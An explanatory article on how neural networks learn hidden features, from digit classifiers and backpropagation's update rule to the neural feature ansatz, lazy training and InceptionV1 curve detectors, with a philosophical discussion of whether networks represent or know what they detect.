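# Learned features in neural networks, and whether a network knows what it represents

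## Hidden layers, features and the question of knowledge

A learned feature is a property of the input, such as an edge in a photograph or the language of a sentence, that an artificial neural network comes to respond to through training rather than through a programmer's instructions. A neural network is a mathematical function with many small elements arranged in layers. Training adjusts the numerical settings of those elements until the network's outputs match a set of examples. After training, many elements in the middle layers respond to patterns that a person can recognise. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study how trained networks work internally, often describe this in mental terms, saying that a network detects edges, represents cities or even knows things. Philosophers have long disagreed about what must be true of something for such words to apply to it. Whether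 they apply to a network depends partly on what happens inside it, and a very small network is enough to show the essentials.

### A network that reads digits

The standard teaching example is a network that classifies handwritten digits. In the version from the mathematics site 3Blue1Brown's *But what is a Neural Network?*, the input is a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, represented as 784 numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white). There are ten outputs, one for each digit from 0 to 9, and the largest output gives the network's answer. Two hidden layers of sixteen elements each lie between the input and the output. "Hidden" means only that a layer is neither input nor output, according to the chapter *Using neural nets to recognize handwritten digits* in the online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*.

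Each element of a hidden layer is a hidden unit, or artificial neuron, and every unit performs the same short calculation. It multiplies each number that it receives from the layer before by a weight, a positive or negative number belonging to that connection. It adds up the products, adds one further number (the bias), and passes the total through a nonlinear function. What comes out is the unit's activation. For a unit in the first hidden layer, which receives the pixel values x₁ to x₇₈₄, this is

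activation = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₇₈₄x₇₈₄ + b)

where σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which squeezes any total into the range from 0 to 1. Many newer networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, instead: it turns negative totals into 0 and leaves positive ones alone. Some such function is essential. A weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum, so without it any number of layers would do no more than one.

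Suppose a unit gives a weight of +4 to three pixels stacked in a column, −4 to the three pixels immediately to their left, and 0 to all the rest, with a bias of −6. If the column is white and the pixels to its left are black, the total is 12 − 6 = 6 and the activation is 0.998. If all six pixels are black, the total is −6 and the activation is 0.002. If all six are white, the positive and negative weights cancel and the activation is again 0.002. With positive weights alone, any bright blob over the column would activate the unit, as 3Blue1Brown points out for a similar arrangement. A detector is anything in the network whose activation rises when a given feature is present, so this unit is a detector for a vertical edge.

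The label "vertical edge" is a little imprecise, though, because the unit responds to roughly vertical edges in one place. Turning one of the three left-hand pixels white makes the boundary begin to slant, but the activation is still 0.88. If the edge moves a few pixels to the right, the unit does not respond at all.

The pattern of input that drives a unit is its receptive field. For a unit in the first hidden layer, anyone can display it by laying out the 784 weights as a 28 by 28 picture. Deeper units take their input from other units, so their weights no longer form a picture of anything, and finding their receptive fields takes more work. (Physiologists also use the term for the region of the visual field that can affect a cell, whatever pattern the cell prefers.)

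The sixteen activations of a layer form a vector, a list of numbers that specifies a point in sixteen-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a weighted combination of the units treated as one axis, such as 0.8 times the third activation plus 0.6 times the seventh. A single unit is the case where one weight is 1 and the others are 0. Directions matter because each unit in the next layer uses one, defined by its weights, and because a direction can serve as a detector when no single unit does. Early studies of image classifiers tied visual properties to individual units. Many interpretability researchers now suspect that larger networks rely on directions spread over many units, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025).

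### How the weights come about

A person could set the weights of the edge-detecting unit above by hand, but in practice nobody does this for any of the whole digit network's 12,960 weights and 42 biases. They start out random, so the network's first answers are worthless.

Training needs examples and a measure of error. The usual examples come from MNIST, a public collection of scanned handwritten digits with their correct labels. It has 60,000 training images in the handwriting of 250 people and 10,000 test images from 250 different people, so the test shows whether the network can recognize digits by writers it wasn't trained on. The error for one image is the sum of the squared differences between the ten outputs and their desired values (1 for the correct digit, 0 for the others). The average of this error over all the training images is called the loss, or cost.

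The squared differences are more useful for training than a count of misclassified images because they shift a little with every small change to a weight. The count usually stays the same, so it can't show which way the weight should move. A sigmoid unit's output also changes slightly when a weight does. By contrast, the perceptron, a kind of unit that Frank Rosenblatt developed in the 1950s, outputs 1 if its total exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise, so a slight change to a weight either does nothing or flips the output.

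A smooth loss and smooth units make gradient descent possible. For each of the 13,002 numbers, the procedure calculates whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. Backpropagation computes these slopes efficiently. The procedure then moves all the numbers a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. This is often pictured as a ball rolling into a valley, with height representing the loss. 3Blue1Brown's *Gradient descent, how neural networks learn* stresses that the landscape has many valleys. Which one the ball ends up in depends on its random starting point, and it may not be the lowest. Even so, a 74-line program in *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* recognises digits with over 96 per cent accuracy.

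The loss depends only on the ten outputs and the ten desired values, so no term in it rewards a hidden unit for responding to an edge, a loop or any other pattern. Both introductions explain why layers might help by guessing that the first hidden layer will pick out short edges and the next will combine them into loops and strokes, a picture common in popular accounts. 3Blue1Brown calls this a hope, and the textbook calls it a heuristic that the trained network may not follow.

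### From designed detectors to learned ones

The idea that a recogniser should use intermediate detectors came before any general method of learning them. Selfridge (1959) described a system called Pandemonium, in which "demons" at several levels pass results upwards. In a first version, each "cognitive demon" did all its own computation. Selfridge then noticed that different patterns often share features, so he moved the shared computation to a level of subdemons below. He thought this arrangement allowed a kind of self-improvement that he was willing to call learning. For years afterwards, designers still commonly chose the intermediate detectors themselves. Kunihiko Fukushima, a Japanese engineer, published a layered network in 1969 with detectors he had designed by hand, modelled on those in mammalian vision.

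Eleven years later, *Neocognitron* (Fukushima, 1980) described a network whose detectors formed in response to the stimuli. The network alternates two kinds of layer, modeled on the hierarchy that Hubel and Wiesel had proposed for the visual cortex. The first kind contains "S-cells", which respond to particular patterns. They are arranged in planes, and all the cells in a plane have the same weights but cover different positions, so each plane detects one pattern anywhere in the image. The second kind contains "C-cells", each of which responds strongly whenever at least one S-cell in a small patch of a plane does, making it insensitive to small shifts in the pattern's position. This addresses the problem with the edge-detecting unit above, which responded in only one place. Each C-cell in the last layer covers the whole image.

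Fukushima called the training "learning without a teacher" because the network received images without labels. For each image, the procedure selected the S-cells that responded most strongly within their neighbourhoods, with at most one per plane. It strengthened each selected cell's connections in proportion to the activity arriving along them, and gave every other cell in that plane the same increases. As a result, different planes gradually came to respond to different patterns. After training in Fukushima's simulations, each stimulus pattern activated only one C-cell in the last layer, and no C-cell there responded to more than one pattern. Fukushima did provide some initial structure by setting the starting weights to give each plane a very weak preference for a different orientation.

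The neocognitron's cells came to reflect whatever patterns appeared in the stimuli, with no way of favouring those that would be useful for a further task. Backpropagation made this possible. Seppo Linnainmaa had published its modern form in 1970, and Paul Werbos applied it to neural networks in 1982, but Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams made it popular in 1986 with *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*. They observed that a task specifies the desired outputs but not what the hidden units should do. In perceptrons, they argued, the "feature analysers" between input and output have connections fixed by hand, and so "do not learn representations". A procedure that also adjusts those connections has to determine when each hidden unit should be active, which "amounts to deciding what these units should represent". One of their demonstrations used the family relationships in two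 invented family trees.

### Two meanings of "feature"

The same paper credits backpropagation with "the ability to create useful new features". Here "feature" has to mean something inside the network, because training can create a detector for edges but not the edges in a photograph. In "the features of a handwritten 7", the word refers to properties of the written digit. Interpretability researchers still use it in both senses. Williams and colleagues complain that it refers sometimes to a unit or a direction and sometimes to a property of the input, such as a curve, the Golden Gate Bridge or positive sentiment.

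Their remedy is a distinction, standard in philosophy of mind, between the vehicle of a representation, which is the internal state or signal that does the representing, and its content, which is what it represents. The two can have very different properties. When the word "red" is printed in black ink, the vehicle is black and the content is the color red. In the digit network, the vehicle would be a certain unit's activation, a number between 0 and 1, and the content would be a vertical edge at a certain place in the image. Which units or directions the network uses is then a question about vehicles. Whether it represents edges, or only patches of brightness that usually accompany edges, is a question about contents, and answering one question may not answer the other.

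From here on, "feature" means a property of the input, and "detector" means the unit or direction in the network that responds to it.

In machine learning, "representation" often refers loosely to any pattern of activation between input and output, whatever that pattern does. Every hidden layer contains representations by this definition. Philosophers usually reserve the word for an internal component whose function is to encode information about something outside the system and so to guide what the system does. The claim that a hidden layer contains representations in this stricter sense needs evidence.

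### Does the network know what a vertical edge is?

Suppose gradient descent, rather than a person, produced the edge-detecting unit. Its activation is high when its part of the image contains a vertical edge and low otherwise, and the network classifies digits well. Does the network know what a vertical edge is?

Researchers have used "know" in ways that would quickly settle whether a network knows what it represents, but in opposite directions. In a caption to the family trees, Rumelhart and colleagues wrote that a network "can be said to 'know'" a set of facts if it can complete each one from its first two terms (the quotation marks around "know" are theirs). By that standard, knowledge is correct output. The digit network would know its digits but could hardly know anything about edges, since none of its ten outputs is about edges.

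In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained small classifiers to predict, from a language model's activations, whether a statement in its input was true. They called their paper *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. If information that can be read from activations in this way counts as knowledge, then a unit that detects edges has knowledge too. But the philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann objected, as Williams and colleagues recount, that a state that carries information is not a belief unless the system also uses it appropriately.

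At least five different claims are in play here, and evidence for one of them need not be evidence for the next. For the unit and the edge they are:

1. The network carries information about vertical edges: the unit's activation varies with their presence, so that an observer with nothing else to go on could tell better than by guessing whether an edge was there.
2. The network uses this information: the activation makes a difference to later layers, and changing it would change the classification in the way that the presence or absence of an edge ought to.
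3. The network represents vertical edges: the activation has the function of standing for an edge, so that a high activation with no edge in the image is an error on the network's part.
4. The network tacitly knows what a vertical edge is: its processing is organised as such knowledge would organise it, whether or not the network can state or consider what it knows.
5. The network knows what a vertical edge is in the sense in which a person does, which includes having true and well-founded beliefs about vertical edges.

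## How backpropagation makes hidden units specialise

Gradient descent could produce the edge detector described above only by changing the weights on its incoming connections, and it changes each weight using the same short formula. The formula explains why hidden units come to respond to particular patterns, and why many of those patterns are ones nobody would have thought to name.

### The update rule

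A hidden unit has inputs x₁, x₂, …, weights w₁, w₂, …, a total input z and an activation h = f(z), where f is a nonlinear function. For a single training example, the unit's error signal δ is the rate at which the loss would fall if z rose slightly. More activity in the unit would reduce the error on that example if δ is positive and increase it if δ is negative.

Raising the weight wᵢ by a tiny amount ε raises z by εxᵢ, because xᵢ multiplies wᵢ, and so lowers the loss by δεxᵢ. Gradient descent therefore changes the weight by

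Δwᵢ = η δ xᵢ

where η, the step size or learning rate, is a small positive number. The change is the input on that connection times the error signal of the unit that receives it, as Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, put it in a longer account of the method.

For an output unit with activation y and target t, the error signal is easy to find. If the loss is ½(t − y)², then δ = f′(z)(t − y), where f′(z) is the slope of f at the unit's present total. A hidden unit has no target, and it affects the loss only through the units it feeds. Suppose its outgoing weights are v₁, v₂ and so on, and the units at the other end have error signals δ₁, δ₂ and so on. Raising z by ε raises h by f′(z)ε. That raises the total of receiving unit k by vₖf′(z)ε, which lowers the loss by δₖ times as much. Adding up these effects gives

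δ = f′(z)(v₁δ₁ + v₂δ₂ + …)

Backpropagation computes the error signals of the output layer first, then works backwards, using each layer's signals to compute those of the layer before it. This backward order gives the method its name.

Over a set of examples, the change in the unit's weights is the sum of the input vectors, each multiplied by ηδ for that example. The weights move towards inputs on which more activity would have reduced the error and away from inputs on which more activity would have increased it. Since a weighted sum measures how well an input matches the weights, the unit becomes more active on the first kind of input and less active on the second.

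Whether a hidden unit's activity reduces the error on an image depends on the unit's outgoing weights. Suppose that a hidden unit in the digit network has a positive weight to the output for 7 and a negative weight to the output for 1. Training moves the unit's incoming weights towards an image of a 7 that scores too low on the output for 7, and away from an image of a 1 that scores too low on the output for 1. The unit's projective field, its pattern of effects on later units, thus shapes its receptive field.

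How much a unit's weights change also depends on the slope f′(z). For a sigmoid unit, the slope is h(1 − h), which is largest when the activation h is 0.5 and close to zero when the unit is almost fully on or off. Weights therefore change most in units that are not yet clearly on or off, which Rumelhart and colleagues believed helped to keep learning stable. A ReLU has a slope of zero whenever its total input is negative, so a ReLU unit learns only from examples that already activate it.

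### A four-pixel example

An example with images of 2 by 2 pixels is small enough to work through by hand. With the pixels in the order upper-left, upper-right, lower-left, lower-right, a vertical bar on the left is (1, 0, 1, 0) and has a target of 1, while a horizontal bar along the top is (1, 1, 0, 0) and has a target of 0. The network has no bias and one linear hidden unit, whose activation is the weighted sum of its inputs. All four incoming weights start at 0.1, the outgoing weight is fixed at 1, the loss is half the summed squared error and the step size is 0.5.

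Both bars initially produce a response of 0.2. The error signals are 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 for the left bar and 0 − 0.2 = −0.2 for the top bar. The upper-left pixel belongs to both bars, so its weight changes by 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.3. The upper-right pixel belongs only to the top bar, so its weight changes by 0.5 × (−0.2) = −0.1. The lower-left pixel belongs only to the left bar, so its weight changes by 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The lower-right pixel is black in both images, so its weight does not change.

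| | Weights | Left bar (target 1) | Top bar (target 0) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.34 |
| After one step | (0.4, 0, 0.5, 0.1) | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.085 |
| After two steps | (0.25, −0.2, 0.55, 0.1) | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.021 |
| After very many steps | (0.3, −0.3, 0.7, 0.1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the second step, the error signals are 0.1 for the left bar and −0.4 for the top bar, which now has the larger error. Correcting it lowers the weight of the pixel that the two bars share. This drops the response to the left bar from 0.9 to 0.8, but the total loss still falls by three quarters.

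After two steps, the unit's response is −0.1 to a vertical bar on the right, (0, 1, 0, 1), and 0.65 to a horizontal bar along the bottom, (0, 0, 1, 1), so it is not a general detector for vertical bars. The lower-left pixel on its own gives 0.55. The unit has learned what separates the two training images, which is mostly that pixel, and nothing in the training set favoured "vertical bar" over any other description of the difference. More examples would not have made this unit a vertical-bar detector, because it is linear. The two vertical bars together cover the same four pixels as the two horizontal ones, so a linear unit's responses to each pair must add up to the same total. Telling vertical from horizontal in general takes several units and a nonlinear function.

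*Neural Network Models of Visual Processing* (Sejnowski and Lehky, 1987) describes a network for computing the curvature of surfaces from shading. The paper raises the same difficulty about the brain, where knowing that a cell responds to oriented bars is not enough to determine what the cell is for.

The feature that separates the classes may not look like a pattern. Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network with six binary inputs and two hidden units to report whether the inputs were symmetrical about the middle. In each hidden unit, training gave mirror-image inputs weights of equal size and opposite sign, so the weighted inputs of every symmetrical pattern summed to zero. The sizes of the weights on each side were in the ratio 1:2:4, which ensured that no other pattern summed to zero. The two hidden units had opposite weights, so each responded to a different half of the 56 asymmetrical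 patterns, and the 28 patterns in each half had no shape in common.

### Why units come to differ

If two hidden units start with the same incoming and outgoing weights, they compute the same activation and receive the same error signal on every example. Their weights then change by the same amounts, so the units stay identical. Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, pointed out that the procedure is deterministic, so nothing in it could separate them. The standard remedy is to start with small random weights.

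Even tiny initial differences can grow. A unit that responds slightly more to one group of images gets a different sum of inputs than its neighbour does, so its weights move in a different direction. Once it has reduced part of the error, that part also shrinks in every other unit's error signal, because those signals depend on the whole network's output. The other units then learn from the error that remains. In the lecture notes *What do deep networks learn and when do they learn it*, Theodosis adds that compromises between features tend to work badly, because a mixture of two edge detectors with different orientations is hardly an edge detector.

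Hidden units don't always specialise, though. Hinton found that weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly after each step, sometimes led two units to develop very similar weights, each half as large as a single unit would have needed. Weight decay favoured this duplication because two weights of ½w have a smaller sum of squares than one weight of w.

### The family-tree network

The family-tree task of Rumelhart and colleagues tests whether this process can find features that are absent from the input. It uses two trees, one English and one Italian, each with twelve people and the same structure. Together the trees yield 104 facts of the form "Colin has aunt Jennifer", using twelve relationships such as father, niece and husband. Given the first person and the relationship, the network has to activate the output unit for each person who correctly completes the fact.

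The input has one unit for each of the 24 people and one for each of the 12 relationships. Any two people's input patterns therefore differ by the same amount, and a person's pattern doesn't encode their age, nationality or family ties. The person units feed six hidden units, and the relationship units feed another six. Both sets feed a central layer of twelve, followed by a layer of six and then the 24 outputs. Because there are only six hidden units for 24 people, the network cannot simply copy its input.

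The researchers trained the network on 100 of the facts, going through them 1,500 times, and held back four. Hinton's paper, which describes the same network in more detail, reports two runs that started from different random weights. The network got all four held-out facts right in one run and three in the other. The *Nature* paper reports only the result with all four correct.

The six units for the first person had come to respond to recognisable features. Unit 1 mainly distinguished English people from Italians. Most of the others did not, so each English person had nearly the same pattern of activation as their Italian counterpart. Unit 2's activation varied with generation and was intermediate for the middle one, while unit 6's varied with the branch of the family. No unit encoded the person's sex, which surprised Hinton at first. But a word like "aunt" or "nephew" already fixes the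 sex of the second person, so the sex of the first is redundant, and one of the six relationship units encoded only the sex of the second person. Hinton expected that adding a relationship like "spouse", which leaves the sex open, would have created pressure to encode it for the first person too.

The missing feature is good evidence that the task determines what hidden units detect. Sex is as obvious a property of people as generation, but training produced a detector only where one would reduce the error. The held-out facts are weaker evidence because there were so few. Still, simple association would have got them wrong, because the first person in each had never occurred with the correct answer in training and had often occurred with other answers. The network also tended slightly to activate the right person's counterpart in the other family, an error we would expect if it stored what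 the two trees have in common. Later researchers found that the network generalised poorly when they withheld many more facts.

Hinton suggested describing a unit by the set of people who activate it, to avoid "awkward questions" about whether the network understands what "old" means. Each unit then divides the people into two groups, and "generation" is the researchers' name for one such division. In a good set of units, the divisions make the regularities of the domain easy to express.

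### The order in which distinctions appear

The update rule gives a single step, and the result of many steps is usually too complicated to calculate. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) calculated this result for deep linear networks, which have a hidden layer but no nonlinear function. The hidden layer doesn't let such a network compute anything more, but it greatly changes how the network learns.

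In their setting the input is an item, such as a canary, and the desired output is a list of its properties. A matrix Σ records how strongly each item goes with each property in the training data. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits this matrix into a sum of modes:

Σ = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each mode links a pattern across items (v) with a pattern across properties (u), and s measures the strength of that link. For a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, one mode separates animals from plants. Its v is positive for the canary and the salmon and negative for the oak and the rose, while its u is positive for moving and negative for having roots. Weaker modes separate the canary from the salmon and the oak from the rose.

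Let a(t) be the strength with which the network has learned a mode after training for time t. If learning is gradual, the starting weights are small and the inputs are uncorrelated with one another, then

a(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

where a₀ is the starting strength and τ is a time constant that shrinks as the learning rate grows. The curve is S-shaped and levels off at s. Starting from a tiny strength ε, the mode comes within ε of its final value after a time of about (τ/s) ln(s/ε). Strong distinctions therefore come first. With a starting strength of 0.001, a mode of strength 3 takes about 2.7τ, and a mode of strength 1 takes about 6.9τ. When the stronger one is essentially complete, the weaker one has reached only 17 per cent of its final strength.

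A mode passes through two sets of weights, and in the simplest case each contributes √a, so their product is a. Backpropagation multiplies the error signal for the incoming weight by the outgoing weight, so the signal is tiny while the outgoing weight is tiny. Growth in each weight speeds up growth in the other, and a increases at the rate 2a(s − a)/τ, very slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the error s − a shrinks. An earlier analysis, *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013), found the same long plateaus followed by rapid improvement. Without a hidden layer, each mode has only one weight and follows s(1 − e^(−t/τ)), apart from its small starting value, so strong and weak distinctions emerge at the same pace.

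The assumptions are restrictive, but nonlinear networks can behave similarly. Saxe and colleagues compared their solution with an earlier simulation of a nonlinear network that learned about plants and animals. Its hidden activations first separated animals from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally individual species. Theodosis describes an experiment in which a purely linear classifier could account for all of a neural network classifier's performance during the early part of training.

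The same tendency to pick up strong, simple regularities makes some tasks very hard to learn. In a parity task, the target depends on whether an odd or even number of certain inputs are "on". If at least two inputs are relevant, no weighted sum of the inputs correlates with the target. A small ReLU network can compute the answer, and ordinary algebra can find the relevant inputs from a modest number of examples. But the expected slope of the loss is almost the same whichever inputs are relevant, as Theodosis explains, and the number of steps gradient descent needs grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Rumelhart and colleagues did train networks on parity, with at most eight inputs. In one solution, for four inputs, the number of active hidden units equalled the number of zeros in the input.

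### The neural feature ansatz

The deep linear theory describes the course of training. A more recent proposal concerns the weights at the end of it, and is meant to cover nonlinear networks too. An ansatz is an educated guess about the form of a solution. Radhakrishnan and colleagues set out the neural feature ansatz in a preprint, *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022), and published it in 2024. For the first layer it is

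W₁ᵀW₁ ∝ (A)^α, with A = (1/N) Σᵢ ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

Each row of W₁ holds the incoming weights of one first-layer unit. Each diagonal entry of W₁ᵀW₁ is the sum of the squared weights on the connections from one input, such as a pixel. The gradient ∇f(xᵢ) gives the sensitivity of the network's output to each input at training example xᵢ. The average gradient outer product, A, combines these gradients over all N examples, and its diagonal gives the average squared sensitivity to each input. The power α is usually ½. Under the ansatz, a trained layer gives large weights to the inputs, and combinations of inputs, that most affect the output.

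In the four-pixel network this is true by construction, since the output is the hidden unit's activation. After two steps the diagonal entries on both sides are 0.06, 0.04, 0.30 and 0.01, with the lower-left pixel's entry by far the largest. In a larger network, later layers could in principle undo or rearrange what the first layer emphasises, so agreement between the two sides is an empirical result.

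The preprint reports a correlation above 0.97 between the two sides for a variety of classification tasks. It also turns the formula into a method for learning features without backpropagation. The method fits another kind of model, computes A from it, uses A to reweight the inputs, and repeats. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) applied this idea to arithmetic with remainders. It states that the match in neural networks is typically high but imperfect, and varies with the architecture, data, starting weights and training procedure.

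*On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (Tansley, Massart and Cartis, 2025), the most thorough examination of the ansatz so far, proves that it holds exactly in deep linear networks if the starting weights of neighbouring layers are suitably balanced, but with α = 1/L, where L is the number of layers. The usual α = ½ is therefore correct only for two layers. If the weights start out unbalanced, weight decay makes the discrepancy shrink exponentially during training. In one experiment with five linear layers, the similarity between the two sides of the ansatz was already 0.915 before training and rose to 1.000, so a similarity above 0.9 does not by itself show that a network has learned anything.

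They also found a nonlinear counterexample. Let the correct output be the sum of two inputs, each counted only if it is positive. A network with two ReLU units, one per input, computes this perfectly, and W₁ᵀW₁ is then the identity matrix. If all four combinations of signs are equally common, each input affects the output half of the time and both do so a quarter of the time, so A has ½ on the diagonal and ¼ elsewhere. No positive power of A is proportional to the identity, so the ansatz fails. The failure is easy to miss because, with α = ½, W₁ᵀW₁ and A^α have a cosine similarity of 0.97, and their Pearson correlation, which ignores any constant added to every entry, is exactly 1. Wider networks can compute the same function in ways that do satisfy the ansatz, so the example disproves it as a universal law but doesn't show that it fails often.

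Tansley and colleagues note that the neural feature ansatz still lacks a theoretical foundation. In 2025, Boix-Adsera and colleagues proposed an alternative that follows from the conditions for a minimum of the loss. *K-Inverse-RFM* (2026), which builds on the learning method derived from the ansatz, states the ansatz only as a high correlation, which is about as much as the evidence supports.

Neither theory fully explains why individual units specialise. In a deep linear network, rotating the hidden layer's activations and adjusting the outgoing weights to match leaves the output unchanged, so the distinction between animals and plants may be spread over every unit. The rotation also leaves the matrix W₁ᵀW₁ unchanged. A nonlinear function can remove this freedom to rotate. In the counterexample, the correct output has a kink where each input crosses zero, and two ReLU units can reproduce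 the kinks only if each responds to one input alone.

### Fitting the data without learning features

A network can also fit its training data while its hidden units hardly change. This happens when the four-pixel example has 10,000 linear hidden units instead of one and is trained as before. Half of the units have a fixed outgoing weight of 0.01 and half have −0.01. Their incoming weights start at random values of about 1 in size, adjusted so that the network's initial output is again 0.2 for both bars.

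Each unit's error signal is now a hundred times smaller, because it passes through an outgoing weight of 0.01 or −0.01, so each incoming weight moves a hundredth as far. The effect of each unit's change on the output shrinks by another factor of a hundred on the way forward. But the effects of all 10,000 units add up, so the output changes exactly as it did before, to 0.9 and 0.4, then to 0.8 and 0.05, and eventually to 1 and 0. The network has learned to tell the bars apart, but no incoming weight has moved by more than 0.006, so the hidden units still have almost exactly the random receptive fields they started with.

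In what researchers call the lazy regime, a nonlinear network's weights change so little during training that its output depends almost linearly on the changes. The network behaves like a perceptron with adjustable sums on top of fixed detectors, except that the detectors are random rather than designed by hand. Jacot and colleagues developed the best-known theory of this kind, the neural tangent kernel, in 2018. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) describes such theories as linearising the network and establishing when that is legitimate.

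The opposite of the lazy regime is the feature-learning, or "rich", regime, as in the title of *From Lazy to Rich* (2024). The size of the starting weights can determine which regime a network is in. If the same 10,000 units begin with incoming weights of about 0.0001, a change of several thousandths is much larger than the weights themselves. Half of the units then end up with weights close to (0.0033, −0.0033, 0.0067, 0), and the other half with the negative of that pattern. Every unit reflects the difference between the bars, although the outputs on the training images are the same as in the lazy network. The theory of Saxe and colleagues assumes small starting weights for a similar reason. The preprint on the neural feature ansatz also reports a closer match in networks that started near zero.

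Correct answers on the training data therefore cannot show that a network has learned features, and correct answers on new data may not either, if random detectors would have done as well. The evidence that the family-tree network learned features is stronger, because random detectors should do badly on its task. With one input unit per person, random hidden patterns would make an English grandfather no more similar to his Italian counterpart than to anybody else, and Hinton rejected such patterns because they eliminate generalisation by similarity. He could also cite the network's weights as evidence. The digit network's 96 per cent accuracy does not establish whether it learned features, so somebody would need to compare its hidden weights before and after training.

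## Whether hidden layers learn edges and strokes

In *Analyzing our neural network*, Grant Sanderson of 3Blue1Brown shows the digit network's first-layer weights after training. He had hoped to find the edges, loops and strokes of the popular account, but the weights look almost random apart from some loose blobs. The network still classifies about 96 per cent of new images correctly, and small changes to its hidden layers raise that to about 98 per cent.

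### Why the digit network lacks edge detectors

Sixteen units could hardly have detected the edges Sanderson hoped they would, because an edge detector in this kind of network works in only one place. The digits fill a central area of roughly 20 by 20 pixels, so detecting just four orientations in each block of 5 by 5 pixels would take 64 units.

The wiring doesn't favour edges either. As Sanderson points out, the training procedure doesn't use the fact that some pixels are next to each other. If someone shuffled the pixels of every image in the same way, people could no longer read the digits, but the network would learn them just as well. Each weight changes according to its own pixel and the unit's error signal, wherever that pixel is. Any tendency towards compact patterns such as edges has to come from the images.

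Some of the apparent randomness is probably left over from the start of training. A weight on a pixel that is black in every image never changes, like the lower-right weight in the four-pixel example, and the corners of the digit images are nearly always black. The length of training matters too. *Visualization of MLP weights on MNIST*, an example in the documentation of the software library scikit-learn, trains a network with 40 hidden units for only eight passes through the data. The network gets 95.3 per cent of test images right, and according to the accompanying text, longer training would make the weights look much smoother. Sanderson shows the digit network's weights only after training, so we can't tell from his pictures how much of each pattern the network learned.

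Sanderson also gave the network an image of random noise, and it classified the noise as a 5 with as much confidence as it would a real 5. He blames the training, in which every image contained a centred digit and the loss always rewarded a fully confident answer. A network with perfect edge detectors could make the same mistake if trained this way, so the weights are better evidence of what the hidden units detect than this error is.

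### Filters trained on photographs

The popular account is much more accurate for convolutional networks. In these networks, as in the planes of the neocognitron, many units share one set of weights, called a filter, and each unit applies it to a different small patch of the image. Backpropagation adds up the weight changes from all positions, so a filter moves towards patterns that reduce the error wherever they appear.

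The most famous example is AlexNet, which Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories (*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, 2012). Its first layer has 96 filters, each covering 11 by 11 pixels in three colours. After training, many filters were patches of parallel stripes at various orientations and spacings, and many others were blobs of colour.

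The striped filters resemble Gabor functions, which are waves that fade out away from the centre:

g(x, y) = exp(−(x² + y²)/2s²) · cos(2πx/p + φ)

Here s sets the size of the patch, p is the width of one light-and-dark cycle, and φ shifts the wave sideways. With φ = 0, the filter has a bright line down the middle and dark bands beside it, so it detects lines. With φ = 90°, the filter changes from positive to negative at the centre, so it detects edges. Rotating the axes gives the other orientations. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes it as widely accepted that networks trained on natural images learn Gabor filters in their first layer.

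*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2014), by Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus, introduced a way to display what deeper units respond to. Zeiler and Fergus took the photographs that activated a unit most strongly and projected its activation back through the layers to the pixels, showing which parts of each photograph contributed. Second-layer units responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours, and third-layer units to textures such as meshes. Deeper units responded to parts such as dogs' faces, and still deeper ones to whole objects in various poses. The visualisations also exposed a flaw in AlexNet, whose first layer had many filters for very fine and very coarse patterns but few for anything in between. Zeiler and Fergus got better results with smaller, more closely spaced filters.

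Later studies confirmed the progression from simple to complex but found more variety in it. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*, sorted the units in the first five layers of a Google image classifier into groups, including detectors for edges, textures, curves, circles and spirals, and crude detectors for eyes and very small heads. Other units didn't fit the popular account. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes one such family, which responds to fine detail on one side of a patch and smooth areas on the other. Olah and colleagues hadn't expected these detectors, but the detectors make sense as a way to find an object's outline against a blurred background.

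### The curve detectors of InceptionV1

Curves are the closest thing in these networks to the strokes of the popular account, and researchers have studied them in unusual detail. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) spent months on ten units in 3b, an early layer of InceptionV1. They argued that the units respond to curves themselves, rather than to something that tends to accompany them, whatever the curve's colour, texture or (within wide limits) radius. They also argued that the units have no important second function and that together they cover all orientations.

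Much of the work with photographs concerned one unit, number 379, which is active in only 11 per cent of cases. Many of the images that activated it most strongly showed clocks, so it might have been a clock detector. The researchers traced its activation back to units in the previous layer, which pointed to the curves in the images. Nick Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by whether they contained a suitable curve, working by hand and without seeing the activations. The strongest activations came almost entirely from curves.

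Strong activations are very rare, however, and most of the images that Cammarata labelled as curves produced a weak activation or none. The researchers partly attributed this to labelling errors and the rarity of clear curves. They also proposed weighting each activation by its size, since a stronger activation has more effect on later layers. By that measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55 per cent of the unit's total activity. The claim that the unit has no second function depends on explaining the other 45 per cent. The researchers did find subtle curves that Cammarata had missed in many of the other images.

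Simple drawn curves raised the curve detectors' activations to as much as 24 standard deviations above their average for photographs, and angles activated them less than rounded shapes did. When the researchers rotated an image, one detector became less active while the detector for the next orientation became more active. But the detectors are fragile, since barely visible changes to a drawing could shift an activation by several standard deviations.

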